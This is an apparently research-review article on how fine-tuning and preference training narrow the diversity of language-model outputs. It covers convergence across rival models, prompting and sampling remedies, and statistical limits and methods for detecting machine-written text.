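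SFT caused almost all of the Think models' loss, removing 62% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Instruct models as losing the most at DPO, which is true only when the loss is measured from the Think model where Instruct training began. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity left after its own SFT. Instruct SFT raised this to 62%, and DPO then lowered it by 23 points. Measured from the base model, the Instruct model had already lost 38 points by the end of SFT, more than it lost at DPO.

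DPO may have reduced the Think models' diversity only a little because little diversity remained by that stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are nearly identical, the preferred and rejected answers in DPO's training pairs are both close to its usual answer, so each pair changes the model only slightly. They did not test this explanation separately.

The Think and Instruct routes use the same three methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues argue that the SFT data determine where the loss occurs. Two related teachers produce similar answers, and a model that imitates them well will be narrow too. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) independently supports this, finding that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources preserved more variety. But besides the number of teachers, the two Olmo routes also differ in subject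 matter, in whether the examples include reasoning, and in the copy of the model from which SFT starts. Despite its wider range of sources, the finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's diversity, slightly less than the finished Think model.

The stories lost diversity in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories in sixteen attempts dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both the Think and the Instruct model. A judge model rated their stories above the base model's in more than 97% of head-to-head comparisons. A user who reads one story therefore gets a better one, and can notice the sameness only by reading several.

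The 93% for RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much. However, the RL-Zero models also improved much less than Think. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they were right on 50 to 61% of first attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their diversity may have survived partly because training changed them so little. The kind of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

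### Suppressing the written-out reasoning

Unlike the Instruct models, the Think models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning might itself restrict their answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the Think models had to answer at once.

The models became less accurate, but their outputs became almost no more varied. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 points on both geometry problems and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Embedding diversity stayed about the same at every training stage, apart from small rises of 0.046 on stories and 0.025 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. By comparison, the Think model's diversity on IFEval had been 0.153 lower than the base model's.

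Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the low diversity is built into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and that users can't undo it by turning reasoning off. The test supports that conclusion for final answers in a format the Olmo team hadn't trained these models to use. It doesn't cover the reasoning, which the researchers removed before measuring diversity, so two replies that reach the same answer by different arguments could count as nearly identical.

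### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model that makes fewer mistakes will also give less varied answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this harmless loss from a real narrowing by comparing the average embedding distance among all sixteen answers, $D_a$, with the distance among only the correct ones, $D_c$. The share of the loss that remains after removing the wrong answers is

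$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that tuning reduces the distance among all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance among correct answers from 0.20 to 0.10. The distance falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, so half of the total loss comes from narrowing the correct answers and the other half from eliminating mistakes.

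The actual share was 83% on IFEval, 57 to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP (another set of short programming tasks) and less than 10% on HumanEval. But the HumanEval figure depends on how diversity is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead of their embeddings, they found the Think model's solutions much more uniform than the base model's.

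Narrowing among correct answers makes voting less effective. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer, and it works only if the model's mistakes differ. With sixteen attempts, it raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, but most of that difference is because the Think model was already at 93%. A fairer comparison is between two models that both got about 49% of algebra problems right. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model without reasoning, whose correct answers were half as diverse.

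On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. If a model's most common answer is the misconception, voting over repeated answers selects it.

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) also traces the loss of diversity to SFT. Fine-tuning on reasoning tasks raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed while lowering the chance that at least one of several attempts would. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse that drop. For someone who can check answers and needs only one good solution, the fine-tuned model can be worse than the earlier version, even though its average answer is better.

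### Repetition already present in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT reveals a tendency toward uniform answers but does not create it. They first gave 100 open-ended requests to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, in two sizes each, and drew fifty answers per request after each tuning stage. After SFT alone, the answers to most requests already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning then raised the averages only modestly. The ranking of requests by answer similarity changed little from one stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

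Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO had a much larger effect in the Instruct line of Olmo 3. Task choice may explain part of the disagreement, because they measured the greatest losses of diversity from DPO on summaries and on questions about what a piece of code does. Fortier and colleagues used only open-ended requests, with a higher temperature and a different embedding model. Their 100 requests also came from a set already known to produce similar answers.

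They left base models out of this first test because base models need special prompts to answer requests at all. High similarity after SFT could therefore have been caused by SFT or already present in the base model. To find out which, they changed the SFT data and checked how this affected metaphors for five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, all in the form "X is a Y". None of the examples used the five topics or the images the model might produce for them. The resulting model still had a clearly preferred image for four of the five topics. Since the training data supplied only the format, the preferences probably came from the base model.

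Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the data and trained a new model. They did this four times, with different images:

- When they added the image that the model already used most, its share of 100 new metaphors reached 48 to 92%, depending on the topic.
- The second most common image gained less.
- The sixth most common image ended up at only 1 to 12%.
- An implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, did not take hold for any topic. The models continued to produce images such as rivers for time and photographs for nostalgia.

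Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim, because the model began to use the implausible metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. In a dataset of millions of examples, a stock phrase from a teacher model may occur thousands of times. The experiment shows that strengthening a base model's existing habits is much easier than creating new ones, but a large dataset could still create them.

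The base models also became repetitive without further training. Given only the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 compared time to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When Fortier and colleagues added "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river. With the same addition, Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of attempts and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

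This fits the view that a base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and that an assistant's greeting leads it to imitate one with conventional taste. SFT would then make that change permanent. But the greeting may work because the base models were trained on the output of earlier chatbots and would reproduce their habits in that context. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have been trained on more assistant-like text than the other two. They did not examine the models' original training data, so they can't trace a preferred image to its source. The most common image also sometimes changed between the base model and its tuned versions, so a base model's habits don't fully predict an assistant's.

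The evidence is also narrow. The training experiments used five topics, one type of request, one 8-billion-parameter model and fewer than a thousand examples, whereas commercial SFT datasets can contain millions.

### When tuning increases variety

Most of these studies included bad answers when they measured diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that only usable answers should count. They gave Llama models and their tuned versions 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described the input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Every model wrote 32 programs per task.

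Programs allow a strict test of meaning. Shypula and colleagues ran each program on a set of inputs and counted it as valid if it finished without errors and always returned something. They treated two programs as having the same meaning if both gave the same outputs on every input, however different the code looked.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models wrote less varied code than SFT models, both in wording and in structure. Yet they produced more programs that were both valid and distinct in what they did, because more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than SFT models did. For example, an SFT model might write ten working programs out of 32, nine of them distinct, while a preference-tuned model might write 24, fifteen of them distinct. The second model supplies more usable ideas, although a larger share of its working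 code is duplicated.

The result is consistent with the evidence of narrowing. It shows that a user who can discard failures may still get more variety from a tuned model. Duplication among valid programs matters more to someone comparing many users' working programs to recognise their origin or find a shared flaw.

Shypula and colleagues also tested 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini judging both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity than SFT models when the score took quality into account, and lower when it didn't. This is weaker evidence than the code experiment because the judge is a tuned model, and there is no test for stories comparable to checking whether code runs without errors.

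The same researchers report in a workshop paper on the programming tasks, *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, that embedding-based measures corresponded poorly to differences in what programs did. This is a reason for caution about Karouzos and colleagues' code results, which rely partly on embeddings.

SFT can also increase diversity directly if the examples are varied enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* fine-tuned four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. The researchers divided the chance that two answers from a model match by the chance that two people from the same demographic group give the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the group, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices.

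Before this training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B had started closest to 1, but its ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

The researchers repeated the experiment with programs that people had written for coding problems. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning brought all four closer to the human level of diversity.

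SFT therefore moves a model towards the diversity of its examples, provided there are enough of them. This is consistent with the large loss in the Think models, whose examples came from two teachers. The result also suggests that the loss isn't permanent, since the models trained on survey answers had already been through their developers' tuning. But a multiple-choice survey is an easy case, with a known population and thousands of recorded answers. Developers have no comparable record of how a varied group of people would answer every request users send to an assistant.

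### Training methods meant to preserve diversity

Other researchers change the training objective instead of the examples. Some have modified the SFT loss so that it pushes less probability onto a single continuation. Slocum and colleagues aim for a similar effect in preference tuning by weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately, and GX-Chen and colleagues do so in reinforcement learning by adding a bonus for rare good answers.

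Diverse Preference Optimization changes the answer pairs that a method such as DPO learns from. Developers sample a pool of answers to each request and score them for quality and rarity. They then pair a rare, high-quality answer, marked as preferred, with a common, low-quality one, marked as rejected. Ordinary preference data don't capture rarity, because a rater who sees two answers can't know how often the model gives each one. DARLING applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A classifier groups a model's answers by meaning, and an answer earns more reward if it is good and few of the others resemble it.

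These methods can increase only the kinds of diversity that their scores measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that researchers have mostly judged such methods by wording and embeddings. It examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, which those measures can miss. Both became more uniform during training, even with techniques designed to preserve diversity. The preliminary explanation is that training amplifies slight preferences in the reward signal. For example, if stories that open in a particular way earn slightly more reward, a model can learn to open every story that way while still varying the plot and vocabulary.

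## Surveys of many models: do different systems give the same answers

Assistants from rival companies often give the same answer even when a request has many good answers. They agree most on one-word choices, such as naming a tree, and much less on the wording and layout of longer answers. Researchers dispute how much of this agreement exceeds what any two sensible answers to the same request would share. The experiments on training stages compared copies of one model, whereas surveys compare how dozens of finished models from different developers answer the same requests. Surveys can therefore measure agreement but rarely identify its cause.

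### The Artificial Hivemind survey

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The requests came from Infinity-Chat, their collection of 26,000 real chatbot queries with no single right answer. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington, *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for Artificial Hivemind effect*, 2026).

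When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so a user who switched assistants would often get similar answers. A few answers from different models were identical.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody knows whether eight is a lot. Fifty answers drawn at random would include about 22 of the models, since each model has a 12.5% chance of not being drawn. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has yet produced the useful comparison, which is the number for 25 writers who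 think differently.

### How much similarity comes from the request

A similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinary next to the weak baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor calling time a river and another calling it a thief.

They obtained the original answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues and sorted them by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped answers whose embeddings lay close together. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 read the answers and named the main idea of each. The table gives the share of pairs above two similarity thresholds.

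| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, grouped by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that similarity scores ranked a same-idea pair above a different-idea pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the request doesn't explain all the similarity.

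The stricter baseline may be too strict. Every answer in it came from a language model, so any style that all models share counts as normal rather than as convergence. If the sorting split one idea into two, some near-identical answers also ended up in the baseline. Human answers to the same requests would avoid the shared style. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

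### The river of time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the answers from 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and a secondary one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. In 750 answers from 15 other, mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver (some answers contained several images). Both sets have one dominant image and many rarer ones, which refutes the description of two clusters but gives little reason to think the models are more original.

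The rarer images also come largely from a few models. Of the 750 newer answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and five of the fifteen models wrote nearly all of these lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of images was 1.86.

Time is an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers on twelve topics by main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time but 23% of answers about nature. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

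### One-word answers from 105 models

In a simpler test that uses no embeddings, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on, in one word, and counted identical answers. The census has 96 such prompts, and most models answered each one eight times.

Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

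Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is, given what all the other models said:

$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{n_a+1}{N+V}$$

Here $n_a$ is how often the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of their answers, and *V* is the number of different answers. If *N* is 800 and *V* is 20, an answer that the other models gave 409 times scores 1 bit, and one that none of them gave scores 9.7 bits. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft.

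When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to agree on the second most common. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. Someone who asks a second assistant for a less obvious suggestion may therefore get the same one as everybody else.

The one-word limit doesn't cause this agreement, since 95% of replies still started with oak without it. But the limit can change which answer is most common, especially for names. Picasso is the most common painter in one-word replies, while replies without the limit most often start with Vincent van Gogh.

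The census also has a human baseline from around 2004, when psychologists asked American undergraduates to list members of 20 of the same categories and recorded each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Some answers that were popular with students were rare among the models. When asked for fruits, 14% of students named an orange first, compared with 3 of the models' 828 answers.

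Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data, because eight answers from one model aren't independent. The models' votes were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers per category, compared with 8.9 for the students. The comparison isn't exact, since the students were writing lists and the models weren't. But the students came from a narrow group, and a broader population would probably have given even more varied answers.

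Parikh also cites an earlier comparison by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that models' answers to creativity tests resemble one another far more than people's answers do.

### Answers meant for software

Many programs that use language models ask for replies in JSON, a data format with labelled fields. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated 31 of the census prompts with 44 models, asking for JSON instead of a plain word.

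The average surprise fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which makes a typical answer about 16% more likely among the other models' answers. The word "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of freely chosen words. Only six models changed by more than chance could explain, and all six became more conventional. The format also changed some individual models' answers. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour every time in JSON but never in chat.

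Asking for XML had nearly the same effect as asking for JSON. YAML and CSV, which models write less often in replies, had no reliable effect overall, and plain square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh therefore suspects that the effect comes from training for tool use, in which models learn to send instructions to other software, usually in JSON or XML. However, all four data formats made "serendipity" more common, so models may also have learned from web text that data fields hold standard values. Parikh tried only one wording for each format, so other wordings might give different results.

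A company that builds a product on a model may get less varied answers in its software than the model gives in chat. This matters for recommendations or brainstorming, but not for reading a date off an invoice.

### Chatbots compared with a web search

While the census measures which option a model picks, a group led by the University of Copenhagen measured the range of factual claims users receive. According to the university's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 phrasings per topic based on real users' questions, and collected about 70 million claims. Even the information from GPT-5, the most varied model, was at least 18.7% less varied than that from a Google search.

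This comparison measures the range of claims each model makes, so it doesn't show that the 27 models made the same claims as one another. A page of search results also includes work by many authors, whereas a chatbot writes every answer itself. But the comparison reflects a choice users face, since they may ask one chatbot where they used to skim several websites.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports that the variety of claims has generally increased over time. It also finds that models' answers on country-specific topics reflect English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language.

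### Similar meaning, different form

Two assistants can give the same advice in very different wording and format. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured meaning and form separately. They gave 18 models 279 open-ended requests, collected at least 30 answers to each, and compared the answers on 25 measures, including sentence content, word choice, length, lists and opening phrases.

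For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers from different models to the same request ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between random answers from the whole collection ($D_{\text{random}}$). They combined the three into one score:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A score of 1 means answers from different models are as close as repeated answers from one model. A score of 0 means they are no closer than random pairs.

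| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The high score for meaning calls for some caution, because most random pairs answer different requests, which makes the random distance very large and pushes the score towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in the original baseline. In the raw embedding distances, answers from different models are still 74% further apart than answers from one model. The low scores for openings and closings are easier to interpret,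 since models have their own habits in starting and ending a reply. Those habits could help someone tell models apart by style.

Embedding similarity may not reflect differences that people notice. Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a sentence-by-sentence comparison, and did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. The answers in one pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85 but differed in content, length and layout, and annotators rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5.

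Whether models seem to be growing more alike depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, in line with earlier work by Nirav Patel and colleagues, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. The distance between families changed significantly on 21 measures, and it grew on 14 of them. Repetition within each model increased on most measures. The one-word census showed no general trend across the major companies once Parikh compared models of similar size.

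### What sampling and prompting can fix

Jiang and colleagues tested a possible remedy, a sampling rule called min-p. It excludes tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the top token's, so it allows more options when a model is unsure. The answers remained very similar (the 81% and 61% in the first table come from this test). Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need more general solutions at the training stage.

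Schaeffer and colleagues reject that inference. The failure of one sampling rule is weak evidence about other rules or about prompts, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training. Min-p may also have been a poor choice. Some of the same critics had earlier reanalysed the human ratings that its inventors collected, and found it no better than ordinary sampling for quality or diversity. These objections undermine the argument, but its conclusion could still be true, since other experiments have increased variety through training.

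To test the effect of prompting, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor request in five ways, for twelve topics and fifteen models. Every rewording made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One measure, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 17 to 29 within a model and from 44 to 120 across all models together.

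The gain in ideas was much less certain. With the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled. Nobody judged whether the new metaphors were good.

Asking models for originality can also lead many of them to the same few new answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named twelve kinds instead of four, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

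Prompting can work only if tuned models can still produce the rare answers. Hou and Tang (2026) tested this in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, using puzzles for which they knew every valid solution. Each of six open models kept returning one solution to a given puzzle, and that solution was usually the same for any two models. When the three main models freely attempted symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the rarest solution appeared in only 4 to 10% of attempts. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out the other solutions, the models found it at least 95% of the time. The extra facts make a puzzle easier, but the result shows that the models could still produce these solutions.

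They then randomised the order in which the prompt listed the options or told the model to search. This increased the effective number of solutions by 11 to 49% of the total available, with almost no loss of accuracy. It worked better than asking for a random choice or raising the temperature. A company could shuffle the options without users having to do anything. But the method can't be used when a prompt contains nothing to shuffle, such as a request to name a tree. It also didn't help with calendar problems, where models preferred the earliest time.

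### Why different models agree

The best-supported explanation for the agreement between models is that base models already share many preferences, which tuning strengthens. Training on other models' outputs probably adds to the agreement, but the role of preference data is harder to establish. Jiang and colleagues did not settle the cause, and no survey has retrained models on separate collections of web text to test whether their answers would still converge.

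Developers train their models on much of the same web text. Parikh took base models from four open training pipelines and compared the probabilities each gave to about six popular answers per category. In 56 to 68% of categories, the base model already gave the highest probability to the surveyed assistants' favourite, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share. But the favourites aren't simply the most common words. If models had picked answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have taken an average of 12% of answers, not 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables named. Models may instead have learned which examples people treat as typical.

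Tuning can turn such a shared leaning into near-total agreement even if two companies share no tuning data. If two base models each name oak in 40% of attempts, they will both name it 16% of the time. If tuning raises each model's share to 95%, they will both name it 90% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had a similar increase, giving the assistants' favourite in 23% of answers before SFT and 54% after. Part of that increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Later preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed the share by only a few percentage points.

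Models built from the same base can still score differently. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base, but V3-0324 scored a fairly conventional 1.61 bits in the census, while V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third most unusual result. V3.2 had gone through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe.

Training on other models' outputs can pass habits directly from one company's models to another's. The Olmo team, for example, used answers from OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Parikh traced the word "serendipity" through Olmo's training. Asked to pick a word, the 32-billion-parameter base model never chose it in 199 attempts. After SFT, it was the top choice, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but in the examples that teach tool use, a simulated random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. This suggests that the habit came from those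 examples, but two smaller model lines never gave the word at any stage, and Parikh didn't retrain a model without those examples. Chatbot text on the web may also carry such habits into base models.

Preference data could make models more alike if raters everywhere reward the same kind of answer. Qiu and colleagues compared models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines and found that the average embedding distance between models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. Since the Allen Institute built both pipelines, the drop may reflect one developer's choices more than a trend across companies. In Parikh's one-word test, DPO moved the Olmo models slightly closer to the other assistants and the Tülu model slightly further away.

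Jiang and colleagues offer indirect evidence about the role of reward models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, it could train a language model to favour that answer. But correlations also tend to fall whenever researchers keep only cases with similar ratings, because less variation remains to predict. The test also doesn't show that different reward models favour the same answers, which they would have to do to make rival assistants converge.

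The way a request is written can also make models agree. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, the models behaved as if they tried the values in the order listed and stopped at the first solution that worked. Reversing the order usually changed the most common answer to the one such a search would then reach first. Two models can therefore agree on a puzzle that neither has seen because both work through it in a similar way.

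## Detection experiments: does tuning make text easier to recognise

Detectors often recognise a tuned model's text more easily than a base model's, but the experiments don't show that low diversity is the reason. Tuning also makes answers longer, tidier and more heavily formatted, and any of these changes can make text easier to recognise. Low diversity helps detection most when someone can compare many texts from one source or question the model directly, and a teacher with a single essay can do neither.

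### What a single text can reveal

A detector can work on a single text only if machines and people differ in how often they write particular texts. Total variation distance (TV) measures that difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_s\big|m(s)-h(s)\big|$$

Here $m(s)$ is the probability that the machine writes text *s*, and $h(s)$ is the probability that a person does. TV is 0 when the two probabilities match for every text and 1 when machines and people never write the same text. Any detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 1% plus TV of the machine texts.

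*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) turns this into a limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate *f*. The detection rate can't exceed *f* + TV, and it can't exceed 1, so the largest possible area is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(f+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,df=\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

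If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and if it is 0.5, the limit is 0.875. A detector used to accuse people of using AI needs a much larger distance. For example, catching 90% of machine texts with a 1% false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The same paper argues that detection will get harder as models imitate people better. In its experiments, larger versions of GPT-2, a model trained only to predict text, produced text closer to human writing than smaller versions. But preference tuning rewards high scores instead of imitation, so it can make a model's text less like human writing even while readers like it more.

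Suppose, as an extreme case of narrow output, that a model answers every request for an out-of-office message with "Thanks for your email, I'm away until Monday." People often write messages like this, but seldom in exactly these words, so TV is close to 1. A detector with that sentence on file could pick out nearly every machine message, but without it, a single copy looks like any other polite email. A reader would become suspicious only after seeing the same words from twenty unrelated senders. The limit on AUROC describes the best possible detector, which has complete information about both kinds of text, whereas a real detector must first learn what the model repeats.

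A small difference is easier to detect with more texts from the same source. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) apply the same limit to a set of *n* texts that all come from a machine or all from a person. If the texts are independent, the TV between the two kinds of set approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. They estimate that the number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the TV between single texts, so half the TV requires about four times as many texts.

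Suppose a model writes "happy to help" in 30% of its emails and people write it in 10% of theirs. Checking only for this phrase gives a TV of 0.2, so one email is weak evidence. Over twenty emails from the same sender, a rule that flags anyone who uses the phrase in at least four of them catches 89% of machine senders and wrongly flags 13% of human ones. The TV for the count is 0.76, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.97. Unlike a single job application, a social media account with hundreds of posts offers this kind of evidence, although its posts may not be independent.

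### How detectors score a text

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars run a text through a language model and measure how predictable its words are. They need no labelled examples of human and machine writing. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of other words the model could have put in the same places. If the actual words are consistently among the more likely ones, the text probably came from a machine.

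Binoculars uses two related models. It measures how surprising the text is to one of them, then divides by how surprising one model's own predictions are to the other. The division corrects for unusual requests. For example, a machine-written recipe for beetroot ice cream contains unexpected words, but so would any other continuation of that recipe.

Tuning should help these detectors if it makes a model choose likelier words and the detector's own model also rates those words as likely. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models as the scorer. It used a benchmark of texts from several older assistants and averaged AUROC with F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The simplest method, which uses only a text's log-probability, scored 66 out of 100 with the base version of Llama 3.2 1B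 and 77 with the tuned version. Fast-DetectGPT improved with a tuned Gemma scorer but got worse with a tuned Llama scorer.

*ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) uses a reward model as the detector, because models trained to earn high rewards should produce text that scores higher than human text. An existing reward model, without further training, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on stories by GPT-4, slightly below Fast-DetectGPT's 0.96. Averaged over three kinds of text, its AUROC was only 0.79, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught just 17% of GPT-4's texts.

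Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers, and to place human texts partly rewritten by another model between the two. AUROC rose to 0.98 and the detection rate to 77%. Most of ReMoDetect's ability at low false alarm rates therefore comes from training on examples of machine text, which makes it partly a trained classifier. It also recognised text from an Olmo model that had been through SFT but no preference tuning, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.99, so a high reward score does not by itself show that a model was preference-tuned. Lee and colleagues suggest that SFT examples already teach a model what people like.

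Some reward models don't score machine text higher than human text. Liu and colleagues tried two that rank well on a standard test of reward models. Both had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.51, about the same as guessing, across different subjects, source models and attempts to disguise the text.

Liu and colleagues' own method avoids training a reward model by comparing a tuned model with its base model. It uses the link between reward and probability behind DPO, and drops the constants:

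$$r(y)=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

A high score means tuning made the text more probable. For example, if each of 100 tokens became 5% more probable, the score would be 100 × ln 1.05, or about 4.9. Using the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the method averaged 92 on the benchmark. Binoculars averaged 88 and ReMoDetect averaged 86.

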